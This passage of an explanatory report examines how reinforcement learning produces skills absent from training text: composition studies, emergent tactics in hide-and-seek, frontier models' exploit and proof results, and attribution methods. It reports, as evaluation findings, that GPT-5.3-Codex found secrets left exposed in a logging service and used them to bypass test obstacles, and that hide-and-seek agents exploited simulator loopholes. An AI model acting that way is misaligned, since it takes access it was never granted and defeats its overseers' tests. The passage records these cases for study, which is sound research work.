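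The result still seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding, probably because the models started with different abilities. Evaluating an expression with several terms is routine in ordinary algebra, so the Algebrarium models may have known how to work through the steps and mainly needed to get each one right. Yuan and colleagues' model usually ignored all but one function, and better accuracy on single functions could not fix that. Improving the steps also made some Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at operations they had already mastered.

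### Practice on whole tasks

Most of the other controlled studies found that practice on separate skills transfers poorly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. A single task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from 0, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A composed task might add two more operations, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps.

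The copy trained on sequences did well on both kinds of task. The copy trained on single operations improved on those but gained little on sequences, and almost nothing when the sequences mixed insertions and deletions. The gap between the copies was largest on tasks that required working along separate branches and then combining the results. Both copies could do the single operations almost perfectly, but the one trained on single operations scored nearly zero on long versions of the whole task.

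He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on failure:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it practised, and C measures how well that practice covers the situations in the whole task. If the practice has the same situations in the same proportions, C equals the number of steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the chance of failure is then at most 20%. But if some situation is ten times rarer in practice than in the task, C rises to at least 200 and the limit to at least 200%, which guarantees nothing. Practice on single operations may never include combining two branches, and then even a perfect score on those operations doesn't show that the model can do the whole task.

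Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found the same pattern with string functions. They fine-tuned a model on solutions that combined three functions, after which its accuracy on new problems combining four was 4.8%. Accuracy rose to 14.8% after 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions, and to 42.6% after the same number of steps on combinations of three. They also removed some functions from the fine-tuning data but kept them in reinforcement learning. Final accuracy on new combinations of three was then 36%, compared with 55% when the fine-tuning data included all the functions, so reinforcement learning did not fully make up for the missing examples.

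*OMEGA* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate skills but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training had not included combinations, so it did not reward models for learning to combine skills. This doesn't explain why accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a different kind of strategy.

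How well a model learns to combine operations depends on the shape of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree. The model learned to solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes it had not practised. But it mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in a − (b × (c + d)). A record that a model can combine four numbers would therefore be incomplete without the arrangements it can handle.

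He and colleagues also tested their model on tasks that needed a skill missing from its training. The model had practised on one-dimensional trees and then had to build trees for points with several coordinates, or extract the task from a story about clinic appointments. Practice on whole tasks helped only modestly. Across these studies, there is fairly strong evidence that models can learn to combine familiar steps, but weak evidence that they can acquire missing ones this way.

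### From small experiments to frontier models

The grammar experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a procedure that was not in any training document and that the base model practically never wrote. But its model knows only 20 letters, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in a frontier model. A frontier model has read many solutions to most common kinds of problem, and a much larger share of its improvement could come from producing those solutions more often. Or it might have so many skills to combine that new procedures are common.

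The shortcuts are also only modestly new. Each one compresses steps the model already knew, and the token limit meant that the model could solve the longest problems only by compressing steps. Proving a theorem or repairing a large program may require an approach that isn't a shorter version of anything the model has done. The grammar has no problems of this kind. The closest ones are in OMEGA and the forward and backward arithmetic, and the models found nothing new on those.

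Those failures may not carry over to frontier models either. The Algebrarium models trained for 100 steps and the arithmetic models for at most 1,000, on 1,024 problems. Developers now train on up to a million tasks, often with tools that give the model new information during an attempt. In a pilot with one 4-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues tested tool use with requests that required one or several function calls. Practice on single calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several.

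The audit is harder to scale up than the training. With 38 rules, a program can decide whether a step is valid and whether the pretraining text could have contained it. For a step in a real proof, a proof checker can still decide validity, but the only way to look for the idea in the pretraining text is to search it, and a search can't prove that the idea is absent.

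## Abilities that developers did not set out to train

In the controlled experiments, researchers picked a skill in advance, built the training around it and then tested for it. Developers of larger systems also find skills they never planned, sometimes only when they test the finished model. An unplanned skill may still have come from documents, because models can learn things from them that developers never meant to teach. Developers can also set out to train a skill that no document describes.

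### Tool use in a game of hide-and-seek

In an early example that involved no text, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world with simple physics (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. The players could move, grab an object, or lock it so that only their own team could unlock it. Their input was a set of numbers, such as the position and speed of whatever was in view.

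Each game had 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Straying too far from the play area cost 10 points. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, yet the players learned to use both:

| Games played | New tactic |
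|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter |
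| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Each tactic gave the other team a new problem, so the players created their own series of tasks, much as the proposer does in Absolute Zero.

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. But their simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and the researchers had not foreseen that a seeker on top of a box could therefore grab it and glide across the floor with it. Some hiders found a different loophole and left the play area behind a screen of boxes.

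The players learned these skills entirely through reinforcement learning in a simulator that people had written, without any documents. Like AlphaZero's new moves, riding on boxes follows from rules that the designers knew, but they had not foreseen it. Which skills appeared depended on the training setup as well as the rules. In runs with a quarter as much experience in each update, players never learned to lock the ramps away, and players in a less varied world went through fewer stages.

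The score was a poor measure of what the players had learned. The hiders' average score kept falling even after they had learned to lock every box, probably because small teams didn't have enough time to lock them all. The researchers tracked the stages of learning by measuring how far the players moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

Saying that players trained on hide-and-seek "can build shelters" would also have overstated their skill. They had built shelters in millions of games, but when a separate test required them to build one around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than players who started from random parameters. The earlier training helped a little on three of the five tests.

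### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is harder to explain because its training did include text from the web. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

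A news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reports instead that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, because a developer could include some security exercises among many programming tasks without trying to produce a model that is good at attacks.

The model did far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The first two results below are from Carlini and colleagues, the next two are from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and the last two are from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

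| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on repaired flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Simulated attack on a company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
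| The same attack: complete successes in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The model also solved the institute's expert-level security puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Epoch AI compared models on about fifteen security benchmarks and likewise found a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks. These tests were easier than real attacks in some ways, because ExploitGym ran with certain defences switched off and nobody was defending the simulated company's network. The model failed to complete a second simulated network.

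### Why "not trained for" does not mean "no source"

Security researchers publish a great deal about software flaws. Carlini and colleagues mention entire research papers on testing media software, and the 41 flaws in ExploitBench came from a public tracker. Anyone can usually read the fixes for flaws in open-source programs. Mythos Preview's training documents therefore probably contain plenty of relevant text.

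Anthropic has not published a list of the tasks it used in reinforcement learning. The system card describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The card also covers monitoring of reinforcement learning, so that stage clearly took place, but its training section doesn't name the tasks.

Carlini and colleagues tested the model on unknown flaws because a model cannot recall a flaw from its training text if nobody had discovered it. One of the flaws it found, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model may still have learned the method from documents, since similar mistakes in other programs could well appear in its training text. But it could derive this particular flaw from code that it could read and run during the test.

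Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, described a case that is better evidence of the model using a method it did not learn from a document. The model carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee wrote that no information on the technique was publicly available. This is an informed judgement about one technique, not the result of a search of the training text.

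Anthropic's explanation is plausible because finding a flaw takes much the same work as fixing one. In both cases, the model reads code, guesses where the mistake might be, runs the program and tries again. Small improvements in reliability also add up over a long task. If every step of the 32-step network attack had the same chance of success, and the first failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 completed steps would mean a success rate of about 95.3% per step. An average of 22 would mean about 97.6%, so halving the failure rate would account for the whole difference. This is only a rough picture, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them.

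If the explanation is right, filtering security writing out of the training text would probably reduce this skill less than filtering biological text reduced biological knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Much of the skill would be ordinary programming, which few developers would want to remove.

The public results cannot show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, though documents and reinforcement learning probably both contributed. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may also differ in pretraining, and no one outside Anthropic can test Mythos Preview's base model. Opus 4.6 had also managed two Firefox attacks in several hundred attempts, so it already had the ability by the lenient standard of pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts.

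### A model trained directly to find flaws

OpenAI had taken a more direct approach two months earlier. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a coding model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The model passed 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

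Its results on security puzzles are less clear. The new model scores 77.6% in the launch post and its predecessor 67.4%, but the two models score the same in the system card, which measures pass@12 on professional-level puzzles. If the launch post's scores are for single attempts, training mainly made the model more reliable at puzzles its predecessor could already solve, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. But the post doesn't give the number of attempts, and the two sets of puzzles may differ.

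Developers' stated training aims are a poor guide to how models compare, and they would not have predicted the ranking on the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack. GPT-5.3-Codex, which the institute also tested, completed fewer steps on average than either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, though it had only half as many runs at the full budget, and finding flaws is only one part of such an attack.

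Unexpected behavior also appeared after direct training. In two of OpenAI's test scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that the designers had mistakenly left exposed in a logging service, and used them to get around obstacles. Like the seekers riding on boxes, the model had used a property of the test environment that its designers had overlooked. OpenAI then fixed the mistake.

### Proofs that no document contained

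In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved several results that mathematicians had sought for decades. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version for the proof checker Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data", which experts still have to turn into understanding.

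In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In finite dimensions, every operator on complex vectors has at least one vector that it only rescales, and the line through that vector is invariant (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). The open question was whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

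Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem is an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. The company says that an internal Claude research model did the work and that its own researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. In an outside audit, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version of the proof, confirmed that it states the right problem, and ran it through three separate proof checkers.

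Both problems were open, so the models could not have copied the proofs from a document, but many of the ingredients were already available. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. After one of OpenAI's earlier results, the mathematician Melanie Wood pointed out in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited.

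Models can also receive ideas outside training. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI later amended the announcement to recognise the contribution of Spanish mathematicians. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been developing the Spanish approach with Anthropic's models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI said it began work after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Whatever happened here, a hint in a model's instructions would not appear in any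 record of its training.

### What the developers disclose, and what a proof can show

The companies have released few details about how they trained these models. OpenAI described the model that disproved a conjecture in geometry in May as a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) attributes a result related to the Riemann hypothesis to an unreleased research version of Claude that drew on decades of earlier work. A general-purpose model may still have had a lot of practice in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, practised on thousands of mathematics questions.

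A model that writes a new proof has done more than repeat a document, but the proof doesn't show whether the model combined published ideas, used reasoning habits it learned from reinforcement learning, or searched long enough to find a proof it would rarely write.

The search can be very large. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. A model that finds a proof in one of every 5,000 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of finding it at least once in 10,000. If a proof checker picks out the correct attempt, a company can publish a proof that its model would almost never produce for an ordinary user.

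Sometimes the source of a proof is obvious. Anthropic used a general-purpose internal model to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took just under two weeks and about six billion tokens. The model had to work out a huge number of formal details, but the plan closely follows Andrew Wiles's original proof, so a reader could trace the main argument to a published document. For the local smoothing proof, an investigator could at most hope to trace individual techniques.

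### What a reader of the sources could have predicted

The hide-and-seek players had no training documents. Someone who read the simulator's code could have guessed that players would hide behind boxes and climb ramps. The simulator's developers didn't realize that a player could also ride on a box until they watched the players do it, though a very careful reader might have noticed the rule in the code that allowed it.

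A reader of Anthropic's short description of Mythos Preview's data would have expected the model to know something about computer security, but could not have predicted how good it would be, because the same description would fit a much weaker model. Even Anthropic, which had the full records, established the size of the jump by testing. Test scores gave outsiders a better warning than the description of the data did. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it was already planning as though each new model might reach the "High" level on its scale of security skill. In February 2026, it classified GPT-5.3-Codex at that level as a precaution.

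A reader who found papers on waves and operators in a model's training text could have predicted that the model would know the standard techniques, but not which open problems it would solve. For the invariant subspace problem, the documents could even have suggested the wrong answer. Go Check Yourself points out that in 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's model proved the opposite, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the model was trained on those papers.

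## Tracing a skill back to the training that produced it

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour that a model has already shown. Researchers developed the main methods for fixed collections of documents, and these methods work much less well on reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text.

### Searching for words and estimating influence

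The fastest approach is a word-for-word search such as *OLMoTrace*, which takes seconds because Liu and colleagues sorted the training text in advance. The sorting works as if someone had copied out the text from every position to the end, then put the copies in alphabetical order. Copies that begin with the same words end up next to each other, so a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. With trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

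Changing a few names can make such a search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming its variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens but far worse on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name split the match into short pieces that many documents share. A similar problem arises when a model applies a familiar method to new numbers.

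Influence functions don't depend on wording. They estimate how much less likely the model's answer would be if a particular document had not been in the training text. The exact test would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

1. Calculate how training on the document would push each parameter.
2. Shrink the push on parameters that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.
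3. Calculate which parameter changes would make the answer more likely, and measure how well the push agrees with them.

As a formula, this is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

where f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the total training loss curves in each direction.

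If a model has two parameters that affect the answer equally, ∇f is (1, 1). Suppose document A would push the parameters by (2, 1) and document B by (0, 2). Without step 2, A scores 3 and B scores 2. But if the other data constrains the first parameter four times as strongly as the second, A's push shrinks to (0.5, 1) and its score to 1.5, while B's score stays at 2, so B has more influence. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

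### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to compare factual recall with simple mathematics. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the whole pretraining text for a single question would take about as much computing power as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

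For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain this gap, because the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method for solving them. For questions about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function that divides the change in y by the change in x. Similar code or mathematics appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most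 factual questions had their own set of influential documents.

The main weakness is that the sample may have missed the documents that most influence reasoning, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the fine-tuning data. They checked the scores in a separate fine-tuning experiment, where removing high-scoring examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

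Factual answers also depend on documents that don't state the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored all 160 billion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding documents that stated a fact, but the influence method was better at finding documents that raised the probability of the right answer when the model trained on them for one more step. Many of these documents only made a common name or type of answer more likely. For example, a page about other American colleges might make the model more likely to answer "USA" when asked where Carleton College is.

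Later work has looked at units smaller than documents. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) traced reasoning to fine-tuning examples, then deleted one sentence at a time to see how each deletion changed the influence score. Most examples that helped with mathematics were mathematical, but programming examples helped too.

Removing a document with a high influence score may have little effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Part of the problem was that common function words and odd tokens in harmless text had raised the scores of whole documents.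 When Coalson and colleagues scored single tokens instead and suppressed about 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

### What changes when the model writes the examples

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rollouts by earlier versions of itself, which the developer may not have kept. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model whose RL questions are public. Some samples repeated a training question word for word, so a search of the dataset could find those questions, but not the reasoning that followed them.

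Even a complete archive of rollouts wouldn't remove the problem that *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a circular dependency. Each rollout changes the model, and the changed model generates the next rollouts. Suppose a model first rewrites "bae" as "a" in rollout 5,000, and the reward makes this shortcut slightly more likely. Thousands of later rollouts then use and reinforce it. Without rollout 5,000, the model might never have found the shortcut, or it might have found it in rollout 5,100. Removing any one of the later rollouts would probably change almost nothing. An ordinary influence function can't distinguish these cases because it treats the rest of the training data as fixed.

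The computation required is another obstacle. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) notes that calculating a gradient for a training question usually means generating new rollouts. There is also little evidence on how accurate attribution is. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analysed the errors of methods that follow a model through training, but tested only supervised learning.

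### Scoring rollouts during training

Hu and colleagues avoid the circular dependency by studying one round of training at a time, since the rollouts are fixed within each round. They choose a target, such as the probability of a particular action or an estimate of future reward, and calculate the gradient that would increase it. A record scores highly if its own training gradient points the same way.

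Hu and colleagues applied this method to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, on games and simulated robots. In a grid game, the most harmful records were often ones where the algorithm had wrongly estimated whether an action was good. Removing harmful records in every round let the players match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. With the method, making a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic took about a quarter of the usual time. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so the scores don't predict what the finished model would do if a record had been missing.

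Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the estimate across rounds. Removing a record shifts the parameters by a small amount Δ, and they follow this shift through each later update:

new Δ = A · (Δ before the update) + B · (Δ at the start of the round)

A describes how the shift persists through the update, and B describes how the shifted model would have collected different data. In a spacecraft-landing game, some records looked harmful within a round but helped the player several rounds later.

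The researchers compared their estimates with real retraining over two rounds on two simulated robots. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient method, so the estimates explain only about 4% to 5% of the variation in the ranks. They still made training more efficient, because a filter can help on average even if it is wrong about many individual records. Leaving out B hardly changed the correlations, but two rounds are a short test of how changes in data collection build up.

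*Learning from the Right Rollouts* applies a similar filter to language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compares each rollout's gradient with the gradient from a set of good worked solutions, then discards rollouts whose gradients point the other way. With a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this raised the share of correct answers from 40.3% under ordinary PPO to 46.1%. Among rollouts with correct answers, the discarded ones had faulty reasoning more often than the ones kept. Scoring took about 0.12 seconds per rollout. At that speed, scoring DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would take about a week, but that model is far larger, so each gradient would take far more compute. The filter also needs examples of good reasoning in advance, and it doesn't identify which rollouts produced a skill in the finished model.

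### A test with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient scores can find the cause of a behaviour by training a model to show a behaviour whose cause was known. The behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would almost never have written "QZXBT" by itself, so Nautiyal first fine-tuned it on ten examples for 200 steps. The model then went through 1,000 steps of GRPO with groups of four rollouts. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a program selected half the rollouts at random and added 8 to the score of any selected rollout that contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received this bonus were the known cause that the gradient scores were meant to find.

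Nautiyal confirmed the cause by retraining, in an earlier and closely matched version of the experiment where the bonus applied throughout. The table gives the change in the share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT":

| Removed from training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the bonus | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| The same number of other rollouts, chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

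These drops are only seven, three and six prompts, but the random removals had no effect in any run. Without the bonus rollouts, the model in the first run still wrote the word on about 65% of prompts, so it had clearly learned a lot from the ten fine-tuning examples.

In the main experiment, several gradient methods then tried to pick out the bonus rollouts, which made up about 9% of the total. Each method chose as many rollouts as there were with the bonus. The shares of correct choices were:

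| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that compared gradients with the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random choice | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The gradient methods did far better than chance, but so did ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about "QZXBT". This is because GRPO learns only from groups with unequal scores. The bonus made scores unequal, which created large gradients, so any method sensitive to gradient size could find the steps where this happened.

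The methods could not find the right rollouts within a step, because they had only one gradient per step. Among the early steps where the model had learned something, all the methods did about as well as chance.

Nautiyal next calculated a gradient for each rollout. The logs contained only hashes, short codes that do not preserve the text, so Nautiyal used new rollouts from a saved version of the model. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT". Responses without it were therefore unusual for the model, and ranking responses by average token probability identified those with the word at least as well as the gradient methods did. After correcting for this, the main gradient method ranked a rollout with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where 50% is chance. When Nautiyal repeated the test for the second run with fresh rollouts from the same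 model, the rate fell from 62% to 53%.

The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone was more consistent. In all three runs, it pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real responses containing the word. As in the toxicity experiment, scoring a long text as a whole may hide the relevant signal.

This study, by a single author, covers one small model, one algorithm and one behaviour that the model had already begun to learn from supervised examples. The planted word is so distinctive that a text search of saved rollouts would find nearly all those that earned the bonus. Gradient methods would be more useful for tracing a skill such as checking a calculation, which has no such marker, but the tracing would probably also be harder.

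### Tracing a habit to a stage or a reward

Researchers have had more success tracing skills to larger units of training, such as whole stages, than to single rollouts. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that Olmo 3 produced the word "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included written reasoning. Of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models without this habit, only one made the word common. This comparison identifies the training stage responsible, but not the examples.

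OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models had increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared rollouts on the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score rollouts with the words higher.

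The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A search of that data alone would have turned up plausible source documents but not the reward that encouraged the habit. OpenAI could trace the habit to the reward because it had the rollouts and their scores. It doesn't report retraining the model without the reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but indirect. Studying only the finished model would not have revealed the cause either. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts that AlphaZero had learned, but those concepts don't show which games it learned them from.

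### Showing that a cause exists and finding it cheaply

Retraining can show that part of the training caused a skill. If the skill disappears when an investigator retrains the model without a particular group of rollouts, but not when they leave out random groups of the same size, that group contributed to the skill. The investigator has to suspect the right group first, though, and repeat the runs to rule out chance.

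Searching this way soon becomes too expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost $202,000, so a separate run for each of its 5.3 million rollouts would cost about $1 trillion. If a single rollout were responsible, an investigator could find it by repeatedly halving the set of candidates, which would take about 23 runs and cost $4.6 million. But halving fails when many rollouts teach the same skill, because training on either half may be enough to produce it.

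Removing rollouts also changes what the model writes afterwards, so later rollouts on the investigator's list may never appear in the new run. Removing a reward, a set of tasks or a training rule is more practical. A ranking of rollouts would not include causes that aren't rollouts, such as the 256-token limit that made long solutions fail in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment.

Gradient methods need much less compute than retraining, and they can already improve a training run by filtering its data. But nobody has shown that they can reliably find the rollouts that taught a model a skill. In Nautiyal's experiment they failed to, even though retraining had confirmed the cause in a closely matched setup. So if these methods find no responsible rollouts, there may still have been some.

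## What public training summaries say about self-generated data

Since August 2025, companies that release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union have had to publish a summary of its training content. Few developers release their whole datasets or a search index of them, so for most models this summary is the only public inventory of data sources. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights.

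### What the EU asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rule also covers open models. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

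The notice names copyright holders first among the people a summary should help. It should also help people whose personal data a company may have used, and businesses that want to check which languages and cultures the data covers. Researchers should be able to assess a model's limitations and risks, and customers should be able to find out whether a company trained on their data. The Commission weighed these interests against trade secrets, so the detail it asks for varies by source:

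| Source | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
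| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other sources | A description in the provider's own words |

Providers don't have to give the proportions of these sources. They can tick one of three ranges for the total amount of text, and the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Reflection's Beam, with 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text, would be in the same range as a model trained on ten times as much.

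### Where rollouts, tasks and verifiers belong on the form

The European Commission wants the public training summary to cover every stage of training, including post-training, so it should include reinforcement learning. But the form's categories fit reinforcement learning poorly. The form defines synthetic data as data created "for training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model", and gives distillation and "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as examples.

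On a literal reading, the word "another" excludes most rollouts. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, for instance, the model learned from rollouts it generated itself. Rejection sampling is harder to classify. In ReST-EM, the model from one round generates solutions, and the researchers then fine-tune the base model on them. A provider could call the generating model another model or an earlier version of the same one. The form includes a question about a provider's own unreleased models, which slightly favours the first option.

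The final category takes any data that doesn't fit elsewhere, so a cautious provider could describe rollouts there. But its examples are mostly human material, such as digitised media, datasets labelled by people and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". Taken literally, the form would treat the parts of a training run roughly like this:

| Part of training | Place on the form |
|---|---|
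| Solutions written by a different model | Synthetic data |
| Scores from a model acting as judge | Synthetic data |
| Filtered solutions from an earlier version of the model | Synthetic data, if that version counts as another model |
| Rollouts from the model in training | Unclear, possibly "other" |
| Tasks and reference answers written by people | Public datasets, private datasets or "other", depending on who supplied them |
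| Tasks the model sets itself | Unclear |
| Verifier programs, tools and rules | Nowhere |

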